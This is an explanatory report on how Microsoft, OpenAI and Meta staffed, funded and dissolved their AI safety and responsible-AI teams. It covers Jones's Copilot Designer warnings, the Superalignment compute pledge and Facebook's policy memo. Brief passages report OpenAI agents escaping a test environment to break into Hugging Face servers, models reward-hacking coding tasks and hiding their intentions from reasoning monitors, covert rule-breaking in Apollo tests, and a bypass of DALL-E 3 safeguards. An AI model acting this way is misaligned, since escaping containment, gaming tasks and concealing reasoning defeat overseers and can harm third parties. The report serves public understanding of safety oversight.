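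This is careful work, probably more systematic than anything a team of 30 could have done for every product. But the main risks named in the case study are violence, nudity and child safety. It doesn't mention the copying of artists' styles, which was the main concern of the 2022 memo about the same product. Microsoft may deal with that elsewhere, perhaps through its copyright lawyers, and it does publish summaries of the data used to train its image models. Still, it is much easier to find successors working on harms a filter can catch than to find anyone whose job is to ask how a product will affect people who never use it, such as the painters whose work it can imitate.

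The reports also show that staff submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance in 2024 and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. In the later period, the Office of Responsible AI's programme for *sensitive uses* handled more than 450 cases, almost a quarter of all such cases since 2019. Sensitive uses are those that could seriously affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, injure them or restrict their human rights.

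Experts may not have spent more time on each product, despite the larger total. Employees now answer a few factual questions about a planned release, and an automated system directs them to the requirements that apply. This should free the experts for difficult cases if the answers are accurate, and Microsoft says it has added quality checks to help ensure that they are.

Microsoft prohibits certain uses, including those banned by the European Union's AI Act, so its rules can stop some projects outright. For everything else, the headline figures give the number of reviews but not how many launches reviewers delayed or refused. Google's count of 500 reviews in 2023 had the same weakness.

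### Shane Jones's warnings

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested image generators on his own initiative. His early 2024 letter to a committee of Microsoft's board, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (Jones, 2024), described three months of trying to get the company to act on his warning about Copilot Designer. Like Bing Image Creator, this tool used OpenAI's DALL-E technology.

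In early December 2023, Jones found a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI himself, and he did. But he was at least as worried about what the tool produced when nobody was trying to misuse it. The prompt "car accident" sometimes produced images of women in underwear beside or on top of a car. He sent examples to the Office of Responsible AI, met the managers in charge of the product, and wrote an internal post that received more than 70,000 views. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it was safer, or at least to add warnings and change its Android rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

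SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that CNBC reproduced Jones's results, so there is little doubt about the images. The account of Microsoft's internal process rests mainly on Jones, but it is quite specific, and he gave it to directors who could check it. He wrote that the office's reporting address forwarded messages to five employees, and that people who used it got no tracking number or promised response time. A senior leader for Copilot Designer told him that reports sent to the office about the product never reached its team.

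If that leader was right, Microsoft had a gap between the office that received warnings and the engineers who could act on them. Ethics and Society had worked in roughly that gap, since its members regularly dealt with product designers. Handling complaints was never its job, however, so it might not have handled Jones's reports any better. Microsoft had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to Jones (Fortune, 2024), who by his own account had already been using them for months.

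The legal department's role is more relevant to Google's choice. On December 14, 2023, Jones published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. His manager soon told him that the legal department, CELA, demanded he remove it and would email him the reasons. Jones deleted the letter, but the explanation never came, and he wrote that the department refused to speak to him directly. Smith had assigned responsible AI to CELA in 2021. If the responsible AI office was still part of CELA, the same department was responsible both for receiving Jones's warnings and for limiting the damage when he made them public.

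That combination is uncomfortable, but it doesn't prove that the office's location caused the trouble. Most companies' lawyers would object to an employee publicly urging a business partner to withdraw its product, especially in a letter that mentioned an unrepaired security flaw. Microsoft's lawyers would probably have objected even if the Office of Responsible AI had been part of engineering. The failure to pass on reports is the more serious charge against the office itself, but any department could have run the mailbox badly.

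Jones had asked Microsoft to copy its own system for cybersecurity reports, which he considered far better, and the company has since described something closer to that. Microsoft says its Security Response Center received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The company also wrote standard response plans for 13 kinds of incident and updated its whistleblower policy to cover AI concerns. It does not credit Jones with these changes and may have planned them anyway as its AI business grew.

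Microsoft wrote in its 2025 report that no "incident-level" event in 2024 resulted from a malfunction or from harmless use of its AI, and that every incident involved somebody trying to misuse a product. Yet in February and March 2024, Jones was complaining that harmless prompts produced harmful pictures. Microsoft evidently did not class these pictures as an incident, so a similar complaint today could pass through the new system without appearing in its incident record.

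## OpenAI's safety teams from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and supplied the models that Microsoft was rushing to its customers, ended three specialist safety teams between May 2024 and February 2026. The best known team did *alignment research*, technical work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. It worked on a problem that OpenAI expected to face some years later, whereas Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had reviewed products and Helen King's evaluators at Google tested models before release. A company in a hurry can postpone work on a future problem without harming any current product.

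### Superalignment

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, launched the Superalignment team in July 2023. In OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that AI much smarter than people could arrive within the decade and that the company had no way to control it. Developers relied on human feedback, in which people rated a model's answers and training pushed the model towards the ones they preferred. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad, which they could not reliably do with a system far smarter than themselves.

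The team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast computing power. Other AI models would help to judge work too hard for people to judge. The researchers would automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the system's inner workings. They would also train misaligned models on purpose to test whether their checks caught them.

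Sutskever and Leike gave themselves four years, and OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The team planned to automate the research, so it needed chips as much as people. "20% of compute is not a small amount," Leike wrote, as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023). Most of the company's existing alignment researchers joined the new team. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence.

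### How the team ended

By then the team had in effect lost one of its two leaders. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn, for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), that Sutskever had no part in directing the team after that month, and that nobody else on it had enough standing in the company to win an argument about computing power.

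OpenAI set each team's share of computing capacity in a quarterly budget, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budgets. Kahn's sources said that senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. Five sources said the shortage grew worse after November. Another said it had troubled the team from the start. If that is right, Sutskever's loss of influence doesn't explain the shortage, because OpenAI was already keeping the team short while he was chief scientist and running it.

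Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He added that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for quite some time. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company.

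OpenAI described this as integration. According to Holmes in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, the company said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm "rather than keep them cloistered". There is a decent case for that, and Google had made much the same one a month earlier for moving its responsible-AI researchers into DeepMind.

But OpenAI changed its research priorities as well as its team structure. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike with a joint post that called for "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing" and careful consideration at every step. Kahn read this as a turn towards testing models under development and away from working out in theory how to make later, more powerful ones safe. If so, the 25 researchers still worked at OpenAI, but the four-year project no longer had its leaders, its deadline or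 its claim on a budget.

The refusals are among the best-documented events in this history, since Leike complained of the shortage under his own name and Kahn's sources gave details. OpenAI's motive is less clear, because other research teams presumably had requests refused too and nobody has published a comparison between teams. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions.

### Checking the 20% promise

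An assurance to a safety team is worth little unless someone can later tell whether the company kept it. OpenAI's assurance was unusually specific, giving a percentage and a period, but it still proved almost impossible to check.

Most people thought OpenAI had promised the computing power to its Superalignment team. In the announcement, OpenAI pledged it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", called the team its "chief basic research bet" for that purpose, and said that many other teams would contribute. OpenAI could therefore give the team very little computing power and still keep its promise, read literally, by using the computing power on the same problem elsewhere.

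The promise was based on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. That amount was fixed, so the promise shrank as a share of the company's total computing power as OpenAI bought more chips. The period ran for four years, to July 2027, but the team was never told how to spread the total over those years, according to one of Kahn's sources. If the power secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year, "20% each year for four years" would give the team 20 units annually and 80 in all, while "5% a year for four years" would give it 20 in all. A third possibility, 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth, would also give 20 in all but leave at least 14 of them to the final year.

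All of Kahn's sources said the team's share of computing never came close to 20%. A New Yorker investigation published in April 2026 put it at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That is far below the first two schedules but consistent with the third, since OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months and could still say that the large allocations were yet to come. The age of the hardware also matters because older chips do less work in an hour, and OpenAI had promised a quantity of computing without setting any standard of quality.

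Altman later described the pledge more loosely, writing on X in August 2024 that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. The original announcement had explicitly distinguished Superalignment from existing work on making products such as ChatGPT safe. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI may have met the target without running any additional experiments on superintelligence.

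Only OpenAI's leaders, who set the budget and ruled on the appeals, had the figures needed to verify this. Team members knew what they had received, but they had no agreed way to express it as a share of the July 2023 total. They also had reason to keep quiet, because people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticise it or risk losing the equity they had earned. Altman said that he had not known of this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. In a 2024 letter on the U.S. Senate's website, Brian Schatz and other senators asked OpenAI about its safety commitments, including the 20%, but such a letter cannot compel a company to open its accounts.

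A verifiable promise of computing power would have specified how many hours on current chips a named team would get each quarter, and given a board committee or outside auditor access to the records. The reported assurance that King's evaluators will keep their access to DeepMind's computers has no published amount, period or auditor.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

In October 2024 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), resigned, and the company disbanded his AGI Readiness team. The team had studied whether OpenAI and the world could cope with AGI. Brundage said that neither was ready, and he did not think this view would be controversial among OpenAI's leaders. He left partly because of constraints on what he could publish.

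The team's economic research passed to Ronnie Chatterji, the new chief economist, but Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024). OpenAI gave no headcount, so it is unclear how many of them moved to other teams at the company. At least one close colleague, Rosie Campbell, left soon afterwards, having worked at OpenAI for almost three and a half years. She told her co-workers that, with Brundage gone and the team dissolved, she thought she could pursue her work better from outside.

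The Mission Alignment team was smaller, and its work was further from research. Altman announced it in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam in charge. According to Data Phoenix, the team's job was to explain OpenAI's mission and the effects of AI to employees and the public, and to check that the company's internal operations were consistent with that mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam "chief futurist".

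Mission Alignment resembled Superalignment mostly in name. Its seven people promoted OpenAI's mission and could not have carried on a research programme that was meant to use a fifth of the company's chips. Some accounts, including The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, treat it as Superalignment's successor, which makes the loss in 2026 look larger than it was. Mission Alignment was more like an internal conscience, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it ever changed a decision.

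### Preparedness and the move into research

OpenAI's closest equivalent to King's group is its Preparedness team, which checks whether models could cause catastrophic harm, for example by helping with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or by breaking into other computer systems on their own. According to *OpenAI Disbands Its Third Safety Team in Two Years* (2026), a blog post by the IT company Fame Systems, the team's first head, Aleksander Mądry, moved to other work in 2024, and Dylan Scandinaro took over only in February 2026.

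The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, its team for assessing catastrophic model risks, at the end of July 2026 and divided the work among existing teams, as part of streamlining before the company sold shares to the public. On August 18 OpenAI denied having disbanded the team, and The Next Web added the denial to the top of its article, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). Both accounts might describe the same event if OpenAI moved many of the tasks but kept a team with the old name. Without a list of who does the tests now, it is safer to say that some of the work probably changed hands than that the team is gone.

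The larger reorganisation earlier that month is undisputed. Wired first reported it on July 10, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose role expanded from vice-president of research to vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily. Chen wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

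OpenAI put its safety staff under a research executive about seven weeks before the news that Google would move its evaluators out of a research laboratory. Both companies said the change would give safety staff more influence. Chen's argument is stronger than Google's on access to developers but weaker on independence, because Glaese is now responsible for both research progress and the teams that may have to delay it.

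Several other people responsible for safety or ethics left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam, who had been chief futurist for about half a year; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics for less than a year. Axios' sources described the wider executive departures as strategic, and one called them a long-overdue removal of weak leaders. OpenAI's chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer left at about the same time, so the company was not singling out safety.

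Also in July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The reported break-up of Preparedness came after the attack and cannot have caused it, and no evidence has emerged that Glaese's promotion or Heidecke's exit contributed to it.

The Safety and Security Committee oversees all these teams. OpenAI's board created it in May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike resigned. Its first members included Altman and the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Fortune (2024) reported that they had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. Because the chief executive was a member, the committee was partly reviewing its own work. OpenAI corrected this in September 2024, when Altman left the committee and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University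 professor who had joined the board that August, became its chair. OpenAI also said that the committee could delay a model's release until its safety concerns were resolved. That is more power than OpenAI ever gave Superalignment, but directors depend on staff to tell them when to use it.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of that staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent research group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a programme manager who had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

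OpenAI said that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also told Forlini of a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it did not disclose what each person had done.

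Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected in conversation, but never in writing, to how he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni was negotiating with other companies over *monitorability*, the ability to follow a model's reasoning by reading the steps it writes down. He wrote that he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

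An executive had given Wang access to an email account for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. She later accidentally opened a sensitive message and, by her account, reported it within minutes. All three denied being the source of a September article about OpenAI's Astra models becoming harder to monitor.

The letter is detailed, but Korbak and colleagues have an obvious interest in the outcome, and the letter confirms that Wang opened a sensitive email and that Balesni passed edited material to outsiders. OpenAI also has an interest, and its statements are too general to test. The two sides differ most on whether the rules were clear. OpenAI called its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was working out its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along. The written policies, with their dates, would do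 much to settle that disagreement.

Whatever the merits of each case, the researchers feared that their former colleagues would now be afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside evaluators. Like the fears of King's staff, this was a prediction by people who had just left. It would be a change from the summer, when 394 OpenAI employees signed a public petition on slowing the automated development of AI. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

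### Departures and papers

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, gave the best-known estimate of how many safety staff the company lost. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the number of people working on the long-term safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen within months from about 30 to about 16 in August 2024. He thought people were "sort of individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated way.

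Kokotajlo had quit four months earlier, so the lower figure presumably came from friends who still worked there. He had also become a prominent critic, and the figure depends on whom he counted as a safety researcher. But Goldman named eight people who had left besides Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman, and OpenAI responded by praising its safety record without offering another number. The estimate is probably about right for the group he had in mind.

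Kokotajlo also complained that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish about risk. None of those researchers reported to a lobbyist, so if he was right, a policy department can shape safety research done elsewhere in the company, and keeping Google's evaluators in a laboratory would not by itself protect them.

OpenAI nevertheless kept publishing alignment research. In December 2024 Melody Guan and colleagues presented deliberative alignment, a way of training a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues showed that one model could catch another cheating on programming tasks by reading its written reasoning. They also found that penalising suspicious reasoning taught the model to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat. Training a model on a narrow set of bad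 answers makes it misbehave much more widely, and that June a team under Miles Wang traced this effect to patterns inside the model. In September OpenAI and the outside group Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment sharply reduced covert rule-breaking in tests but did not eliminate it. By 2026 Korbak was investigating why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor.

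The author lists help explain how OpenAI could publish these papers despite the departures Kokotajlo counted. Sutskever, Leike, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu all co-wrote Superalignment's December 2023 paper, and all had left by August 2024. Baker and Leo Gao, who also co-wrote it, stayed and published the work on cheating fifteen months later. Kokotajlo said that some of those who remained had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Other contributors were new to OpenAI. Korbak had previously worked at Anthropic, a rival developer, Balesni had helped found Apollo, and Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. A count of departures leaves out such arrivals, and sixteen people can still write many papers when they have new colleagues and much better models to study.

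Alignment research at OpenAI therefore seems to have changed, rather than ended, after the company dissolved Superalignment. Most of these papers deal with models that already exist or are close to release, which Altman and Brockman said in 2024 should be the focus. None of the papers clearly continues Superalignment's central project, an automated researcher that could align systems beyond human understanding. Some leading scientists would not consider that a loss. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, were among those who thought the focus on such distant dangers was overblown.

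The headcount and the list of papers do not measure whether OpenAI acted on its researchers' findings. In their letter, Korbak and his colleagues asked the company to make no further changes that would make its models harder to monitor. A paper on why monitorability fell would appear on the list whether or not OpenAI agreed to this request.

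## Leaked documents on risk work under Facebook's lobbying department

At Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in October 2021, the people who wrote the rules on what users may post reported to the executive in charge of its lobbyists. This was much the same arrangement that worried Helen King's staff at Google. Thousands of pages of leaked documents, many written by employees for one another, describe how it worked. No other technology company has left such a detailed record of risk staff reporting to those who deal with governments.

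### Content rules and lobbying in one department

Joel Kaplan, a former deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush, led Facebook's public policy department. The department lobbied governments around the world and included Monika Bickert's content policy staff, who wrote the rules on hate speech, violence and misinformation. Engineers and researchers on Facebook's *integrity teams* tried to reduce misinformation and abuse, often by changing the software that ranks and recommends posts. They worked on the product side of the company and did not report to Kaplan, but his department reviewed their proposals.

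At Facebook, content policy probably came under the lobbyists as the two functions grew together, not through a single transfer like the one Google planned for its evaluators. The department gained power as the company's political risks grew. Hao (2021) reports in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* that after Donald Trump won the 2016 election, Kaplan advised Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, to tread carefully. Facebook had traditionally left product decisions to the executives in charge of each product, but BloombergQuint reported that the policy team suddenly seemed to have a veto.

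Kaplan's department could therefore influence risk work both by managing the content policy staff directly and by objecting to an integrity team's project before launch.

### The memo of December 2020

In December 2020 a data scientist who was leaving Facebook posted an internal memo, *Political Influences on Content Policy*. The data scientist wrote that significant changes to the news feed and to recommendations went through a review that included the Public Policy department, which commonly vetoed launches that would hurt politically sensitive people or organisations. The memo gave examples, with links to the internal discussions.

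In one case, in July 2020, somebody vetoed a set of changes to how Facebook recommended groups because certain producers would lose traffic and might accuse Facebook of political bias during the election campaign. The memo quotes the objection but does not identify who made it.

Another concerned "repeat offenders", publishers that Facebook penalised for repeatedly posting misinformation. In early 2020 Public Policy staff asked for many of these designations to be reconsidered, mostly those of large conservative publishers such as Breitbart and PragerU. One request described a publisher as "extremely sensitive" and willing to complain publicly about bias. Facebook overturned many of the designations.

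In India, Facebook staff considered designating a politician named Singh, who regularly posted hate speech, as a "dangerous individual". Ankhi Das, the head of public policy there, objected that this would damage Facebook politically, and Singh stayed on the platform while staff discussed the case for six months. Facebook banned him in September 2020, after the Wall Street Journal published the story. This is the best supported of the three examples because a Facebook spokesman confirmed that Das had raised the political fallout, though he said her opposition "wasn't the sole factor".

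These cases mostly show the department intervening in other people's decisions. The memo contains less about how the shared reporting line affected content policy staff, but it quotes an employee who said many of them had described feeling pressure to make recommendations policymakers would like. The employee blamed the shared leadership of content policy and public policy. An engineering lead on Civic Integrity, the team that worked on elections, complained that Facebook was asking the same people to apply its principles consistently and to anticipate how governments would react.

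Other departing employees made similar complaints. An integrity researcher wrote in a resignation letter that decision makers had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" promising projects. CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* dates the letter to August 2020. BuzzFeed News reported a critical farewell note that November from a member of the policy organisation itself.

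The data scientist was resigning in frustration and may have remembered mainly the projects that were lost. The memo collected cases in which Public Policy had intervened but didn't count the launches it had reviewed and let through, so it proves that political vetoes happened but doesn't show how common they were. In the comments, one colleague disagreed, saying that Facebook already removed too much speech and that outside fact-checkers had politics of their own. Another agreed with most of the memo but feared that governments would retaliate against a more independent Facebook and prevent it from doing its other good work. The data scientist admitted that the trade-off was hard and doubted that the argument was "fully-coherent".

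### One fact-check from start to finish

The memo's most detailed case began in 2019, when the anti-abortion group Live Action uploaded a video claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. Health Feedback, one of the outside organisations Facebook relied on to check such claims, rated the claim false, and Facebook labelled the video accordingly.

Live Action lobbied Facebook to reconsider, and Republican senators also complained. Facebook then filed a complaint with the International Fact-Checking Network, which oversees the fact-checkers, that the people behind the rating had ties to advocacy groups. It also reclassified the video as "not eligible" for fact-checking. No published rule allowed this, so staff relied on a new draft policy, which Facebook later reconsidered and, as far as the data scientist knew, never released.

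The network investigated and found that the fact-checkers should have disclosed their affiliations, but it upheld the rating. Yet Facebook's exemption still seemed to be in force when the data scientist wrote the memo.

Facebook had reasonable grounds to complain, since the fact-checkers had failed to disclose a possible conflict of interest. But if that had been its only concern, it could have restored the label once the network upheld the rating. The influence of Kaplan's department on the outcome is less clear. The data scientist attributed the exemption to political lobbying and linked to a discussion of it by Zuckerberg, but the memo describes no decision by Public Policy. Zuckerberg could have given way to the senators even if the content policy staff had worked in another department.

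### What Frances Haugen disclosed

The memo was also among the documents that Frances Haugen, a product manager who had joined Civic Integrity in 2019, disclosed in 2021. She had made disclosures to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and her lawyers gave redacted copies to Congress, according to Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*. *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, says the collection included research reports, proposals, presentations and staff conversations.

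Some of it supports the memo's claim that Facebook made exceptions for powerful people. A system called XCheck treated influential users differently. NPR reported that Facebook had created it largely to avoid a public backlash from them. Facebook's Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on individual posts, criticised the company for not being open enough about the system. Facebook replied that it had asked for the board's review to explain itself better.

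Staff conversations about right-wing publishers are more ambiguous. Employees argued over whether to restrain these publishers, and senior staff often held the others back, according to the Benton Institute's summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. The messages contained no mention of equivalent debates about left-wing publishers. Senior staff may have been protecting Facebook's relations with Republicans, or they may have been stopping employees from acting on their own politics. The documents did not include all the messages, so they do not show which motive was more common.

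A dispute over hate speech, which the Washington Post reported from other internal documents, shows a single decision more clearly. After two years of work, researchers proposed that Facebook's software focus on removing the worst posts, most of which attacked minorities, before anyone saw them. The report, excerpted on Election Law Blog, says that Kaplan and other executives balked at the plan because they feared the new system would favor some vulnerable groups by protecting them. The documents establish what the researchers proposed, but the account of the executives' motive comes from two unnamed people familiar with the debate.

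Facebook also rejected integrity proposals for commercial reasons. In 2017 its chief product officer, Chris Cox, set up a task force to study whether pursuing engagement (clicks, comments and time spent on the site) was making users more politically polarised. The task force found a correlation and proposed fixes, but admitted that some were "antigrowth". Hao reports that most were not adopted and that the task force disbanded. An independent content policy department would have removed one obstacle to such proposals, but the executives responsible for growth would still have had reason to refuse them.

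### "One of many groups consulted"

Facebook spokesman Corey Chambliss said that Public Policy was "just one of many groups consulted" on these decisions and that no team's opinion counted for more than another's, according to Business Insider's *A 'lobbyist who has to make the president happy'* (2021), which summarized Politico's reporting. Another spokesman dismissed stories about Kaplan's influence as "warmed over conspiracy theories". Facebook also said that a "curated selection" from millions of documents could not support fair conclusions about the company (Fortune, 2021).

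The point about selection is fair, especially for claims about how often Public Policy got its way. But a group can be one of many and still have a veto. If a launch needs the agreement of five departments, any one of them can stop it. Facebook could have answered the criticism better by publishing how many launches Public Policy had opposed and how many of those had gone ahead.

A policy department can also give useful advice. Facebook staff who defended the practice cited the department's knowledge of translation, local politics and regulation. The data scientist replied that an independent team could supply the language skills and local context. On regulation, the memo distinguished obeying the law from bargaining with governments, and said an independent team could also advise on the law. When bargaining, a policy team that controlled content decisions could offer politicians favourable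 treatment, and politicians would know to ask for it.

In September 2026, a Santa Fe jury found that Facebook had wilfully misled people in New Mexico about several subjects, including whether it enforced its rules equally (Hendricks, *Potential $219 billion penalty*, 2026). Jurors found no proof that it had made false claims about removing harmful content (Schuettler, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*, 2026). Meta said it disagreed with the verdict. In October, a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion (Scripps News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026). The finding on equal enforcement fits the memo's account of special treatment, but the jury was judging Facebook's public statements and did not have to decide which department had caused the exceptions.

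### How Twitter and Google separated the two jobs

Facebook could have separated content policy from lobbying. An employee commenting on the memo pointed out that Twitter's content policy and public policy staff had separate reporting chains. Business Insider also described a firewall at Twitter and reported that Google's two teams answered to different superiors. The data scientist said that Facebook itself had a clear separation in its advertising policy, and wanted the same for ordinary posts. Under this proposal, lobbyists would still explain the company's decisions to politicians but would no longer help to make them.

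None of this shows that Twitter or Google made better decisions. Politicians could still call their chief executives, and no comparable leak shows what happened when they did. Google's trust and safety staff may also have been less separate from its lobbyists than they looked. By January 2024, both groups belonged to Global Affairs. Either they had always reported up to the same senior executive, or Google had brought them together after 2021.

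### Three teams that Meta ended

Facebook dissolved Civic Integrity in December 2020, the month of the data scientist's memo. After the presidential election, the company was rolling back many of its election measures even though its data showed more posts breaking the rules, according to the encyclopedia article *2021 Facebook leak*. Facebook said it had merged the team into a larger integrity group so that its methods could spread. Haugen planned to accuse the company of relaxing its safeguards too early and so helping rioters organise the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Nick Clegg, the vice-president of policy and global affairs, was responsible for government relations and also defended the company's safety record to its employees. He prepared them for Haugen's accusation in a 1,500-word memo, according to The New York Times' *Whistle-Blower to Accuse Facebook of Contributing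 to Jan. 6 Riot, Memo Says* (2021).

In September 2022 Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which had examined the possible harms of new products. Meta said other teams would continue the work. Financial pressure may have contributed, since Meta's shares had lost more than half their value that year (Taylor, 2022).

The Responsible AI team lasted until November 2023. Its history is the most useful of the three for judging Google's transfer, because politics appears to have changed the team's work even though its reporting line stayed the same. Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, asked the AI director Joaquin Quiñonero Candela to start the team in 2018, with a broad brief to study how Facebook's algorithms affected society. Its five original members hoped it would eventually evaluate the company's AI projects and stop those that broke its guidelines.

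That August, Trump and other Republicans accused Facebook of suppressing conservative views. Three weeks later Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the team was created, and bias in algorithms became the team's top priority. The team got more money and staff, but Hao found that it never received a mandate to work on the recommendation systems that spread misinformation. She attributes this to Kaplan's and Zuckerberg's worries about alienating conservatives. Facebook said it had built the team "because it was the right thing to do" and denied that it had chosen to focus on bias to protect its growth or prepare for regulation.

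Bias was a real problem at Facebook. The company was running thousands of AI models and had checked almost none of them for bias, and the US housing department accused it of illegal discrimination in its housing advertisements. So the team probably did useful work, although on a much narrower subject than its founders had planned.

When Meta disbanded the team, it moved most members into the group building its generative AI products and said this would bring them closer to development. Microsoft and OpenAI gave similar reasons for spreading out their specialists. Schroepfer had told Hao that product teams would take on more of the work as a field matured, but that "the central team is still needed" to keep up with new research.

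### Automated reviews in 2025 and 2026

Meta later automated much of the reviewing. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) describes internal documents on a plan to automate up to 90% of the risk assessments for its products. Previously, human assessors had to approve an update before it went to billions of users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases an AI system instantly returns a list of risks and requirements, and the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements before launch. People review a project if it involves new risks or the product team asks them to.

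Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results, but the documents show that it was considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Both could be true, because most updates in a sensitive area may be low-risk. Somebody still has to recognise the exceptions, and Meta gave much of that job to the product teams. Zvika Krieger, who had directed Responsible Innovation until 2022, pointed out that most engineers and product managers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges them partly on how fast they launch. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years in Facebook's public policy department, thought automation could reduce duplicated work as long as people checked the results.

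In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) reported that the company gave no number, while Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* put the total above 100. Michel Protti, the executive in charge, told staff that Meta had replaced "bespoke, manual reviews" with a more consistent process. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to have language models take over more of the human review of posts and advertisements by the end of 2026.

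Automating reviews with a questionnaire might reduce the case-by-case intervention that the 2020 memo described, because lobbyists would have fewer people to pressure over individual launches. But somebody still writes the questions and decides which answers require a human reviewer. Political or commercial pressure on those decisions would affect thousands of launches at once, and fewer reviewers would be left to notice and object.

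### How far this applies to Google

Facebook's content staff made daily decisions about named politicians and publishers, who knew when a decision went against them and could complain to a senator. King's evaluators produce technical findings about AI models. No politician has a personal interest in whether Gemini gives too much help with a nerve agent, and a lobbyist would find it harder to dispute a test result than to argue that a video was opinion. So the most common pressure in the Facebook documents should be much weaker on Google's weapons tests.

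Global Affairs even has a reason to want those tests done well, because governments care about them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that in June 2026 Meta was the only major American developer not submitting its AI to federal review. A company that shows its models to government testers will want to find any serious problem before they do.

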